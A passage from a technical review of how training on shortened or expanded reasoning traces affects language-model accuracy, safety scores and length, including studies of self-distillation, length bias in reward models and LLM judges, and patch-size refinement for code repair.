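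A gentler instruction tells the teacher not to shorten its answers to hard problems too much and to keep case analysis and a final check. With this instruction, Qwen3-8B scored 65.8% on AIME25, seven points more than with the plain instruction, but its MATH500 responses were only 32% shorter instead of 57%.

Hugging Face results also include models given the plain instruction without CRISP training. The instruction alone shortened Qwen3-8B's MATH500 responses by 39%, much less than CRISP training did. Training probably shortens responses further because the teacher is updated from the student every 50 steps, so it becomes more concise as the student does. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, training raised MATH500 accuracy from 71.3% to 82.1%, but the instruction alone raised it to 80.8%.

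Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found that results also depended on the token limit when the teacher saw the full solution. The students matched or beat the original models at limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but only matched them or did worse at 32,000 to 38,000. Any test of a shortened model should therefore give the original model enough tokens to finish.

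### Later tests of concise teachers

In CRISP, the teacher gives feedback only on text the student has written. If the student has started an unnecessary check, the teacher can suggest a better next token but can't remove what the student has written. Dong and colleagues therefore fine-tune the student briefly before this training starts. They sample one solution per problem with an instruction to be concise, keep it if the answer is correct, and train the student to write it without the instruction.

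At the 8,192-token limit, their Qwen3-8B student scored 92.0% on MATH500 with 1,115 tokens per response, compared with 89.6% and 2,102 tokens for their version of CRISP. The higher accuracy may again come partly from more responses finishing within the limit. The shorter responses are a clearer gain, although the reported lengths exclude responses that the limit cut off. Unlike CRISP, the first stage also needs known answers.

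A concise teacher doesn't always make a student concise. Ruan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation*, tested Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model for images and text, with a larger model as teacher. When they rewarded each token only for being likely under a concise prompt, average responses grew from 2,120 tokens to 2,250. Their own method scores each token with two prompts, one asking for little reasoning and one for a lot:

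A_t = log p(y_t | concise prompt) − log p(y_t | thorough prompt),

where y_t is the student's token, and both probabilities also depend on the question and the text so far. An equals sign in the middle of a calculation is about equally likely under both prompts, so it gets a score near zero. A token that starts a third check is likelier under the thorough prompt and gets a negative score. With this difference as the reward, responses fell to 910 tokens and average accuracy over nine benchmarks rose from 52.9% to 57.0%.

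The failed version doesn't contradict CRISP, because the reverse KL also includes the student's own probabilities. The student starts as the same model without the instruction, so CRISP already compares a concise prompt with an ordinary one. Ruan and colleagues' method strengthens this contrast, and it also worked when a frozen copy of the student did the scoring. The 8B model's responses fell from 1,140 tokens to 520 with accuracy unchanged at 67.3%, while a 122B model's fell only from 3,420 to 2,810 and its accuracy rose by 1.5 points.

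### Rewriting or self-sampling?

The methods differ in what developers must generate, how they keep the solutions correct, and whether they need to know the answers beforehand.

| Method | Text to generate | Safeguard for the content | Known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | One rewrite per solution, plus the original if a model writes it | The original's steps and an answer check | Helpful, but the original's answer can stand in |
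| Shortest of N | N solutions per problem | An answer check | Required |
| ConPress | Several solutions per problem, three to a prompt | An answer check | Required |
| CRISP | New solutions throughout training | The teacher's probabilities only | Not required |

Rewriting often takes the least compute if good solutions already exist. A rewriter has to read the original and write one shorter text, whereas shortest-of-16 selection throws away at least 15 solutions for every one it keeps. ConPress generated 231 million tokens to get 11 million for training. Self-sampling is more competitive when there are no solutions yet, because rewriting then requires generating the originals too. CRISP's scoring takes fairly little compute, since the teacher can process all positions of a finished solution at once, but the student must keep writing new solutions while it trains. CRISP also leaves no set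 of finished short solutions that people could inspect or use to train another model.

A self-sampled solution has no original text to preserve, and checking its answer is more informative than checking a rewrite's because the model wrote the solution without seeing the answer. But the model may use a different method from the one the developers wanted to teach. CRISP doesn't check the method or the answer, so it can also make a wrong solution more concise.

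Shortest-of-N and ConPress need known answers, so they are mostly limited to subjects such as maths and programming, where a program can check the result. Without that check, choosing the shortest response would reward guesses and unfinished work. Neither method produces training data from a problem that the model never solves. If an expert has solved it, a rewriter can still turn the solution into training data.

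It is unclear which approach produces the better student at the same length. In Munkhbat and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o wrote new solutions instead of rewriting the students' own, so the results on MATH don't show that rewriting would have done the same damage. Yang and colleagues' method lies between the two, since the student writes each trace and a larger model shortens it. This keeps the training data closer to the student's own reasoning than if the larger model had written the solutions from scratch, though the final wording is still the larger model's.

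## What can be lost along with the extra words

Removing words from a solution does no harm if the words were redundant. Checking that the shortened solution still has the right answer doesn't show that they were, because a student model has to solve new problems and may need some of the hesitations and false starts that a finished solution doesn't.

### Correct solutions that make a model worse

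Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, tested this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They had the model write 800 correct solutions to maths problems unaided, at about 12,000 tokens each, and another 800 after showing it a correct solution, at about 2,000 tokens each. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set.

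| Model | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Trained on unaided solutions | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| Trained on solution-guided ones | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

Training on the unaided solutions changed little. After training on the guided ones, the model failed about a third of MATH500 problems, up from about one in thirteen. The model wrote the guided solutions with a complete reasoning trace in view, so they resemble shortened rewrites with a length ratio of about 0.17, although the prompt asked it to solve the problem, not to shorten anything.

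Kim and colleagues also varied the model's input, using 100 problems that it solved in at most half its attempts. They counted occurrences of ten words that usually express doubt, such as "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check".

| What the model saw | Correct | Tokens | Doubt words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the problem | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its reasoning trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
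| A guided solution written earlier | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| A solution with its full reasoning trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

If the model had shortened everything equally, 1,873 tokens would have contained about 26 doubt words instead of 8.8. In the second row, seeing the write-up at the end of a solution, which gives the answer in about 640 tokens, shortened the new trace by only 8%. Most of the doubt words disappeared when the model saw the full trace, which is what a rewriter normally sees.

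### Why a writer with the answer leaves things out

Kim and colleagues' explanation is that a solver doesn't know which approach will work, so it needs to express doubts and run checks that let it change course. A writer who can already see the solution doesn't need to do this, so a student that imitates the writer learns to proceed as if it had the solution too.

One of their problems is to count the ways to place eight rooks on squares of one colour on a 9 × 9 board so that none attack each other. Unaided, the model considers a general counting method, writes that it might get complicated, and tries other ideas before finding that the squares of one colour form two separate grids, 5 × 5 and 4 × 4. The guided solution states this split almost at once. Both solutions reach 40,320 by the same calculation, but a student can learn how to look for the split only from the unaided one.

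The same pressure can arise when the model with the solution only scores text. Solution-informed self-distillation works like CRISP, except that the teacher sees a solution instead of an instruction to be concise. Robert and Qader describe the signal for each of the student's tokens as

log [ p(y_t | x, s, y_<t) / p(y_t | x, y_<t) ],

where x is the problem, s the solution, y_t the token and y_<t the text before it. The value is negative for tokens that the solution makes less likely. These tend to include "wait" and "maybe", so training discourages them.

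Kim and colleagues found that the teacher and student models differed more than average at every doubt word measured, and by up to 6.8 times the average at "Hmm". In their experiments, training the student to match the teacher cut AIME24 accuracy by about 41% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 46% for Qwen3-1.7B and 12% for Qwen3-8B. Prompting the teacher to express as much uncertainty as possible didn't prevent a large loss of accuracy.

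In one example, the retrained 7B model had to count the ways to fill a 2 × 3 grid with digits so that the two rows, read as numbers, sum to 999 and the three columns, read the same way, sum to 99. The model worked out that the digits in each column must add up to 9, multiplied 10 × 10 × 10 and answered 1,000. But the column condition also requires the top row's digits to add up to 8, which leaves only 45 grids. A copy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning found this requirement and then tested its answer on several examples.

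### Removing doubt directly

In a companion paper, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave five models problems without the solutions and told them to "proceed directly without expressing uncertainty or doubt". They collected 800 correct solutions from each model and trained it on its own solutions. All five did worse on AIME24. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B fell from 80.0% of the 30 problems to 43.3%. Seeing the answer can't explain these losses, but the instruction may have removed useful calculations along with the doubts, and that might explain them.

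A more targeted test penalised doubt words during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Each token has an advantage A_t, which is positive if the attempt did better than the model's other attempts at the same problem. For the ten doubt words, Kim and colleagues replaced this value with

min(A_t, −0.5),

so that training discouraged them even in correct solutions. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with solution-informed self-distillation. This is the best evidence that losing expressions of doubt causes some of the damage. A useful control would have penalised ten equally common words unrelated to doubt, because suppressing any frequent word might disrupt the model's reasoning.

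Blocking doubt words only at test time had a milder effect. In the companion paper, it lowered accuracy by around 10%, and the models sometimes expressed doubt in other ways. Adding doubt could also correct wrong solutions. The researchers cut off wrong solutions by two base models, inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the models continue. About 15% of the solutions then reached the right answer, more than when the models continued from the same point without the phrase.

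When four reasoning models questioned a step without a visible error, their work so far was wrong only 24.4% of the time on average. A rewriter with the full solution could safely delete many of the unjustified doubts. The student has a harder task because it can't identify in advance which of its own doubts are justified.

### Was the solution visible?

The CRISP and ConPress models kept their MATH500 accuracy while using nearly 60% fewer tokens, and neither method showed the model a solution. Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, also had success with concise reasoning written without privileged information. They had Gemini 3 Pro carry out tasks on websites and trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on Gemini's successful attempts. Gemini didn't see the hints that a separate judge used, and it succeeded more often with a reduced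 thinking budget than with the default. The student's success rate rose from 31.0% to 41.5% on the WebArena benchmark and from 33.3% to 51.5% on an enterprise platform it hadn't been trained on. Web tasks may also depend less on expressed doubt, since a mistake can show up on the page.

CRISP hides the solution but still lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the harder AIME25, so hiding it isn't a complete safeguard. A visible solution doesn't always do harm, either. *OPSD Compresses What RLVR Teaches* (Kim and Lee, 2026) tested on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), in which an informed teacher scores the student's own attempts, separately on correct and incorrect attempts at maths problems. Training only on correct attempts shortened responses substantially and preserved accuracy, while training only on incorrect ones lowered accuracy.

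Kim and Lee suggest that, in long traces, an informed teacher is better at recognizing redundant text than at supplying a better next step. They therefore propose OPSD as a final compaction stage, after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Their result is compatible with the damage from the 800 guided solutions. In OPSD the student writes each attempt without help, so a correct attempt still contains the search that led to the answer, whereas the guided solutions omit most of that search.

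Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, tested whether the content of the solution matters. Qwen3-8B can answer directly or write a long trace first, in thinking mode. They trained it in direct mode with a teacher in thinking mode and varied what the teacher saw. The scores are averages over three maths competitions.

| Teacher saw | Student tested in thinking mode | Student tested in direct mode |
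|---|---|---|
| No training | 63.1% | 19.3% |
| The problem's own solution | 65.0% | 33.1% |
| No solution | 65.3% | 44.6% |
| Another problem's solution | 65.1% | 33.2% |

In direct mode, the student did 11.5 points better when the teacher saw no solution. Showing the teacher a solution to a different problem did as much harm as showing it the right one, even though it couldn't give away the answer. Some of the harm may therefore come from having any finished solution in the prompt, which could push the teacher toward the same polished style. This explanation is tentative because the scores in the last row varied widely between runs.

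The effect also depends on the student's existing habits. Robert and Qader report that a teacher given a solution lowered the accuracy of thinking models by up to 17% in relative terms but helped ordinary instruction-tuned models, which presumably had less deliberation to lose. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) traces the harm to a small share of tokens on which teacher and student strongly disagree. Its method gives the teacher only as much of the solution as the student can currently follow. With eight attempts per problem, the resulting students' solve rate on competition problems was 6.7 percentage points higher than that of students trained with standard OPSD.

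### Familiar problems, hard problems and the size of the cut

Solution-informed self-distillation had earlier produced short, accurate answers in chemistry and programming. Kim and colleagues point out that the tests closely resembled the training data. The chemistry set had 2,400 questions of only six types, and a tenth of those questions served as the test. The programming set used the same 131 problems for training and testing, with some test cases hidden during training.

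Adhinarta and colleagues repeated the programming experiment with separate training and test problems. The method, SDPO, raised scores by about 17 to 18 points on hidden test cases for the problems used in training. On new problems, it lowered the accuracy of three models by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning raised it by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 points. In science, both methods improved scores on the subject used for training. But SDPO training on any one science lowered average accuracy in the other areas by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised it slightly. SDPO changes more than length, so these losses are not all due to missing text.

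The number of training problems had a similar effect in Kim and colleagues' experiments. When SDPO trained the model on 128 problems or fewer, the model quickly reached high scores on those problems, and its responses became up to eight times shorter. The fewer problems it trained on, the more accuracy it lost on AIME24 and MATH500.

A large cut in output length doesn't always reduce accuracy on hard problems. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B improved from 30.0% to 43.1% on AIME24 while using 21.6% as many tokens. During reinforcement learning, the method cuts off unusually long attempts only if every sampled attempt at the problem was correct. The training also rewards correct answers, so the gain may not come from brevity.

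*Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) uses a similar rule, called a mastery gate, which rewards shorter reasoning only on problems the model has already learned to solve. The method stops shortening before accuracy collapses, then trains for accuracy again. Someone making rewritten data could likewise shorten only the solutions to problems the student already solves reliably and keep the originals for the rest.

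Later training may repair some losses if the shortened solutions keep enough of their intermediate steps. In *Zipping the Thought* (2026), models were first trained on solutions that combined operations into larger steps. They then learned through reinforcement learning to solve problems that needed a smaller step, while models trained on answers alone did not improve.

### Refusals, unanswerable questions and other languages

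Shorter reasoning can also affect behaviour that maths scores don't measure. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, compared models before and after various forms of shortening. Most of the methods they tested don't use rewritten data, so the results are only indirect evidence about rewriting. For example, L1 uses reinforcement learning to control length, and "Be concise" is an instruction in the prompt. TokenSkip, which removes tokens from the reasoning, is closer to rewriting.

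The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. The first column of scores gives the share of responses to 400 harmful requests that a safety classifier judged safe. The second gives the completion rate on harmful tasks that require several actions, so lower is better. Unanswerable questions are ones whose answers aren't in the accompanying text. The multilingual test covers 29 languages.

| Method | Safe responses | Harmful tasks completed | Unanswerable questions recognised | Multilingual accuracy | Tokens on harmful requests |
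|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 55.5% | 75.8% | 65.9% | 682 |
| L1, exact-length version | 58.8% | 61.7% | 79.0% | 68.2% | 553 |
| "Be concise" | 63.0% | 52.0% | 73.4% | 69.0% | 880 |
| TokenSkip | 65.3% | 54.3% | 75.0% | 60.3% | 500 |
| Preference training | 65.0% | 55.4% | 75.0% | 65.6% | 648 |

L1 made Qwen3-8B less safe but improved its multilingual accuracy and its recognition of unanswerable questions. On the smaller DeepScaleR-1.5B, it barely changed the safety score but reduced recognition of unanswerable questions from 51.0% to 34.6%. A method's side effects on one model therefore don't reliably predict its side effects on another.

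The amount of shortening doesn't explain the safety losses. TokenSkip shortened responses to harmful requests more than L1 did, but its safety score fell by 3.5 points, compared with 10 for L1. The instruction "Be concise" made these responses 29% longer, but the safety score still fell by 5.8 points. Zeng and colleagues suggest that training may overwrite safety behaviour, or that a shorter trace leaves less room to consider possible harm. Neither idea explains the "Be concise" result, because the instruction changed no parameters and didn't shorten the responses. The smaller differences are also uncertain, since the safety classifier disagreed with human labels in about 10% of 513 sampled cases.

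Zeng and colleagues trained the variant in the last row themselves. They took preference pairs from two public collections and kept only those in which the better answer was also the shorter one. The pairs were ordinary responses, not rewrites of the same answer.

On GSM8K and MATH500, the variant shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 19.3% with almost no change in accuracy. The model scored 63.0% on MATH500 before training and 63.4% after, but the same base model scored 95.7% in the CRISP tests. A tight token limit or strict grading may explain the gap between the two baselines, and either could affect the measured savings. On AIME24 and AIME25, the variant used 4.5% and 6.7% more tokens and lost 3.3 points, or one problem, on each.

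Qwen3-8B's safety score fell by 3.8 points, and its other trustworthiness scores fell by less than one point. On DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the same training raised the share of safe responses from 71.5% to 82.2%, recognition of unanswerable questions from 68.4% to 75.2%, and multilingual accuracy from 40.7% to 45.0%. Shorter reasoning therefore doesn't have to make a model less trustworthy. Zeng and colleagues didn't test the choice of pairs and the training method separately, so it is unclear which produced these results.

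### What to test besides familiar problems

Anyone who makes shortened data should compare the student with the model before training and with a student trained on the original outputs. Without the second comparison, a loss caused by fine-tuning itself can look like a loss caused by shortening. The test set should include types of problems missing from the training data and problems that the original model solves only sometimes.

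Recovery from mistakes needs to be tested separately, for example by giving each model partial solutions that contain an error and measuring how often it still reaches the right answer. Counting doubt words is easier but misses other phrasings, so Kim and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 count every expression of uncertainty. It counted an average of 21.4 per response before training and 9.2 after SDPO.

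Token counts should cover the whole response, not just the reasoning trace. In *When Internalization Fails*, student models whose reasoning was cut off after a fixed number of tokens at test time wrote more text afterwards, which reduced the savings. Training on the text that the teacher wrote after finishing its reasoning gave the best trade-off between accuracy and length. This doesn't contradict the results for solution-guided traces, because the paper compared this target only with other shortened targets, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B, which had less established reasoning behavior to lose.

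Evaluations should separately score refusals, responses to unanswerable questions, and performance in each language that users need. An average could have hidden L1's safety loss behind its multilingual gain. Someone should also read a sample of the responses to harmful requests, because the automatic labels are sometimes wrong.

For reasoning tests, Robert and Qader recommend several runs, problems published after the model's training data was collected, and a second model family. The second family matters because even a random training signal can raise the scores of Qwen models, but not those of Llama or OLMo. They also recommend pass@k, since average accuracy can rise while a model loses some of its solution methods.

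## Longer versions as training targets and in preference data

An expanded version can be a target that the student learns to reproduce, or one half of a preference pair. As a target, the longer text may help the student reason. In a preference pair, its length can reveal which answer is better, and a model trained on many such pairs can learn to judge answers by length.

### Padded solutions as targets

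The C3oT experiments of December 2024 were an early test, now mainly of historical interest. Kang and colleagues had GPT-4 expand the GSM8K solutions, mostly with explanatory notes, rereading and checks, and trained Llama 2 students on the expanded solutions. They also trained students on a labelled mixture of expanded and shortened solutions, then asked those students for brief answers. Lengths in the table are relative to those of the student trained on the original solutions.

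| Training data | 7B accuracy | 7B length | 13B accuracy | 13B length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 37.4% | 1 | 48.1% | 1 |
| Expanded | 39.1% | 4.10 | 49.7% | 4.08 |
| Originals and shortened, asked to be brief | 36.9% | 0.43 | 47.1% | 0.42 |
| Expanded and shortened, asked to be brief | 37.3% | 0.41 | 48.1% | 0.42 |

The expanded solutions raised accuracy by 1.7 points for the 7B student and 1.6 for the 13B student, at four times the output length. The test has 1,319 questions, so a gain of 1.7 points is 23 questions. Either gain alone could be chance, though both students improved.

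If the padding had taught the students to reason better, they should have kept their advantage when answering briefly. The 7B student kept 0.4 points of that advantage and the 13B student kept 1.0. These differences are too small to determine whether a student has to write the long text to benefit from it.

### Expanding expert solutions

Mendes and colleagues (February 2026) started from solutions with real gaps, which volunteers had posted online. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 417 past AIME problems that it had failed to solve in 32 attempts each.

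Ordinary fine-tuning on the expanded versions gave high scores on the training problems but worse results on new ones. Mendes and colleagues attribute this to the forced derivations in some expansions, which the student copies along with the sound ones. Their method, called DAIL, therefore compares the student with two frozen copies of the original model. The informed copy sees the expert's full solution. The other copy is deliberately uninformed. It gets the prompt with only the final answer and intermediate numbers, which leads a model to skip derivations. At each token of an expanded solution, training minimises

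D(q ‖ p) − γ D(q ‖ n),

where q, p and n are the next-token distributions of the student, the informed copy and the uninformed copy, D is the KL divergence also used in CRISP, and γ is 0.1. This moves the student toward the informed copy and slightly away from the uninformed one. The loss at one position is lowest when

q(v) ∝ [ p(v) / n(v)^γ ]^(1/(1−γ)).

Suppose the informed copy gives 50% to a token that continues the derivation and 50% to one that jumps to the known result, while the uninformed copy gives them 10% and 90%. The ideal student then gives them 56% and 44%. The effect is small at any one token, but it applies at every token of the solution.

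The table shows the results for one attempt and for 128 attempts per problem. BeyondAIME has 100 problems at the level of the hardest AIME questions, and IMO-AnswerBench has 400 olympiad problems.

| Benchmark | pass@1, before | pass@1, after | pass@128, before | pass@128, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 9.8% | 8.8% | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| BeyondAIME | 4.1% | 4.3% | 41.0% | 46.0% |
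| IMO-AnswerBench | 6.8% | 6.4% | 33.5% | 37.8% |

A single attempt was no more likely to succeed after training, but the student solved more problems at least once in 128 attempts. That helps if someone can check the attempts, but much less if the user sees only one answer. Some of the AIME gain may also be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 128 random guesses would include the right one about 12% of the time, and a model whose wrong answers vary more is more likely to hit the right one by chance. BeyondAIME's answers have no upper limit, so its five-point gain is more convincing.

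The contrast with the uninformed copy contributed only part of the improvement. On BeyondAIME, the student scored 41% at 128 attempts before training, 44% after training only to match the informed copy, and 46% after full DAIL. Training it to match the uninformed copy lowered its score to 38%. The contrast made a bigger difference to single-attempt accuracy when the informed copy wrote the expansions without token-by-token collaboration with the student.

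### Steps, computation or style?

When a student model improves after training on expanded solutions, the gain could come from the steps that the original solutions left out, from having more tokens in which to compute, or from the solutions being in a model's own style.

A familiar style is not enough by itself. Mendes and colleagues gave the model only the final answer to each problem, had it write a solution in its own words, and fine-tuned it on the results. This student did worse than the original model, as did a student trained on the unchanged expert solutions, even though the ideas in those solutions were correct. This suggests that a student needs the expert's ideas in a form it can follow. But both students were trained with ordinary fine-tuning, so the training method may explain part of their difference from the DAIL student.

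Mendes and colleagues trained the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen3, a reasoning model, on solutions to 669 olympiad proof problems. Full reasoning traces would have been too long to generate, so they stopped each one at 256 tokens, and the models learned only from the opening of each solution. When tested with limits of 512 to 4,096 reasoning tokens, the trained models did about as well as the untrained ones did with twice the tokens, so more computation doesn't explain the results.

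These limits are far below what Qwen3 models normally use on such problems, so the trained models may just have reached their answers in fewer tokens. The expert solutions may not have been necessary for this. When Mendes and colleagues trained a student on equally long excerpts from a much larger Qwen3 model, it solved 55% of problems within 128 attempts at the 4,096-token limit, compared with 49% for the DAIL student. At 512 tokens, the DAIL student solved 18% and the other student 15%.

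The best evidence that the steps themselves help comes from two puzzle tasks. The informed copy received each step through a maze in one task, and a grid of oranges at every stage of spreading rot in the other. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 13.5% to 20.6% on the mazes and from 5.0% to 10.5% on the grids. The student must also be able to follow the steps. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is weaker at maths, solved 24% of BeyondAIME problems within 128 attempts both before and after training.

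Added steps in a familiar style therefore seem to be more useful than padding, but no experiment has isolated their effect. Stepwise-Querying did better when it expanded each step separately, though its expansions may have differed in length as well as content. A cleaner experiment would expand the same solutions to the same length twice, once with the missing steps and once with filler. The student would write both versions, and the models trained on them would have the same token limit at test time.

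### How a model learns to score length

A reward model gives each answer y to a question x a score r(x, y). For a preference pair with a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻, training minimises

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The loss falls as the gap between the two scores widens, whatever feature of the answers produces the gap. If the better answer is usually longer, giving longer answers higher scores lowers the loss, and length is much easier to detect than an arithmetic mistake.

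Preference data from people often favors longer answers. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, found this in HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations that people had compared for helpfulness. They then had GPT-4 judge the same conversations. GPT-4 mostly agreed with people when they had chosen the longer answer, but much less often when they had chosen the shorter one. The people may have had good reasons for liking longer answers, but GPT-4 favored them more strongly than people did.

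Expanded versions allow a test for this bias that keeps the solution's result fixed. For each GSM8K question, Fein and colleagues had three solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These were a correct one averaging 171 words, its expanded version averaging 477, and an incorrect one averaging 184. A reward model that scores correctness should rank the original and expanded correct solutions above the incorrect one equally often.

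The table shows how often five reward models did so. The "corrected" columns show the results after Fein and colleagues removed a direction associated with length from each model's activations.

| Reward model | Concise correct | Verbose correct | Concise, corrected | Verbose, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
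| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

The older DeBERTa model did no better than chance on solutions of ordinary length but scored 83.7% on the verbose ones, although only the length had changed. A test with long correct answers and short wrong ones would have made it seem good at maths.

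The four newer models had the opposite bias. AllenAI-Llama-8B fell from 81.2% to 56.2% when the correct solution became verbose. The developers of these models had curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. Some of the drop may reflect real errors, because an 8B rewriter can add mistakes to a solution while keeping its answer.

### Removing one direction

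A reward model converts a question and answer into a long list of numbers, its internal activations, and its final part converts that list into a score. Fein and colleagues averaged the lists for the verbose correct solutions and for the concise ones, then subtracted the second average from the first. Scaled to a length of one, the difference is a direction p that points from concise to verbose. For any new answer with activations h, they remove the part of h that lies along this direction:

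h′ = h − (p · h) p.

The final part of the model then scores h′ instead of h, and nothing needs retraining.

Suppose the list had only two numbers, the first tracking verbosity and the second tracking correctness, and the score was correctness minus verbosity. A verbose correct solution with the numbers (4, 3) would score −1, and a concise wrong one with (1, 2) would score 1. Removing the verbosity direction sets the first number to zero in both lists. The scores become 3 and 2, so the correct solution now scores higher.

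For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the correction reduced the gap between concise and verbose solutions from 25.0 points to 6.4. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it reduced the gap only from 7.5 points to 5.5, which suggests that some models represent length in more than one direction. DeBERTa was near 46% at both lengths after the correction, because it could not distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones once length no longer raised its scores.

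The correction slightly lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models picked the best of 64 sampled GSM8K solutions, the accuracy of their picks rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The gain was probably small because scores and lengths had been only weakly correlated among these ordinary samples. The maths direction may not suit every kind of request, and Fein and colleagues computed a new one for tests on open-ended requests.

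### Why a test needs expansions and truncations

A judge that chooses a longer answer may be rewarding its length or its content. To separate the two, Soumik (2026) built 50 expansion pairs and 25 truncation pairs for *Judging the Judges*. An expansion pair contains an answer, averaging 64 words, and a longer version, averaging 178, that elaborates without adding facts. A truncation pair contains a thorough answer, averaging 485 words, and a version cut at a sentence boundary to about 40% of its length.

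The 24-word and 96-word Natalia solutions would form an expansion pair. The 24-word solution and its first sentence, which stops before the total, would form a truncation pair. The table shows which version in each pair three kinds of judge would choose.

| What the judge rewards | Expansion pairs | Truncation pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Longer version | Complete version |
| Completeness | Tie or shorter version | Complete version |
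| Brevity | Shorter version | Cut version |

A judge that rewards length and one that rewards completeness would look the same if tested only on truncation pairs. Testing only on expansion pairs would have a similar problem, because a judge that chose the shorter version might just prefer brevity.

Soumik tested five models from 2024 and 2025. The middle column is the share of expansion pairs in which the judge chose the longer version minus the share in which it chose the shorter one, so zero means no preference.

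| Judge | Expansion pairs | Complete version chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

All five judges identified the complete answers, but Llama and the two Gemini models also favoured padding. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 came closest to judging answers by completeness, although a score of −0.12 is a net difference of only six pairs.

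Sixteen of the 50 "expansions" turned out shorter than the originals. Soumik kept these pairs and scored every pair by actual length, so a judge that chose the longer text in those 16 was choosing the original over the rewrite. Dropping the 16 pairs would have given a clearer test, and checking the length ratio would have been enough to identify them.

More careful instructions made the bias worse for some judges. When Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning and a rubric that included completeness, and ran each comparison in both orders, GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.28 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.14. The rubric may be partly responsible, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes the same problem in reinforcement learning with rubrics. In one such experiment, criteria that rewarded including something carried 90.2% of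 the weight, and responses that met more of them tended to be longer.

Formatting affected the judges even more than length did. Four of the five strongly favoured text with headings, bullet points and bold type over the same content in plain prose. On a sample of 30 pairs, they chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human readers averaged 57%. If a rewriter adds headings as it expands a text, a test of length will mix the effects of length and formatting, so both versions should use the same format.

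### Preferring the smaller code change

In software, *Refine After Generation* uses the same idea to train a model rather than to test one. The paper, published in August 2026, first compared successful patches (code changes) from 28 automated repair systems with the developers' fixes. The median system changed 2.2 times as many lines as the developers did. Prompting for small patches seemed to make little difference, since systems with that explicit instruction wrote patches about as large as those without it.

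To create training data, the researchers had GPT-5.2 lengthen developers' patches with unnecessary helper functions, comments, special cases and rewritten code. The student learns to undo these changes. In 328 further examples, the input and the correct output are both the developer's original patch, so the student also learns when to leave a patch alone.

To make the preference pairs, the researchers had the fine-tuned student write ten refined versions of each oversized patch. They paired every version larger than the developer's patch with the developer's patch and marked the larger one as the worse answer. They then trained the student directly on these pairs, without a reward model.

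The table shows averages over four repair systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The student is Qwen3.5-27B.

| Patches | Issues resolved | Lines changed, relative to developers |
|---|---|---|
| Before refinement | 325 | 3.42 |
| Refined by the untrained model with a prompt | 293 | 1.37 |
| After fine-tuning | 276 | 1.15 |
| After fine-tuning and preference training | 332 | 1.04 |

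After fine-tuning alone, the student cut too much and resolved fewer issues than the untrained model. Preference training restored the lost accuracy and made the patches slightly smaller still.

*Refine After Generation* attributes the recovery to pairs that contrast the developer's patch with the student's overly aggressive cuts. This doesn't fit how the researchers chose the pairs, because every rejected patch was larger than the developer's. More likely, many rejected patches were also wrong, so the pairs taught correctness as well as size. The pairs also came from 411 issues that the student hadn't trained on before, and the extra training may have helped. Another round of ordinary fine-tuning on those issues would have tested this.

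The averages also don't show that, across the four systems, the final student broke 93 working patches while repairing 121 that had failed. A project with good tests can run them on each refined patch and keep the original when the refined one fails. This raised the average to 354 resolved issues, with patches 1.19 times as large as the developers'. But these were the benchmark's own scoring tests, so a project with weaker tests should expect a smaller benefit.

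### Balanced pairs

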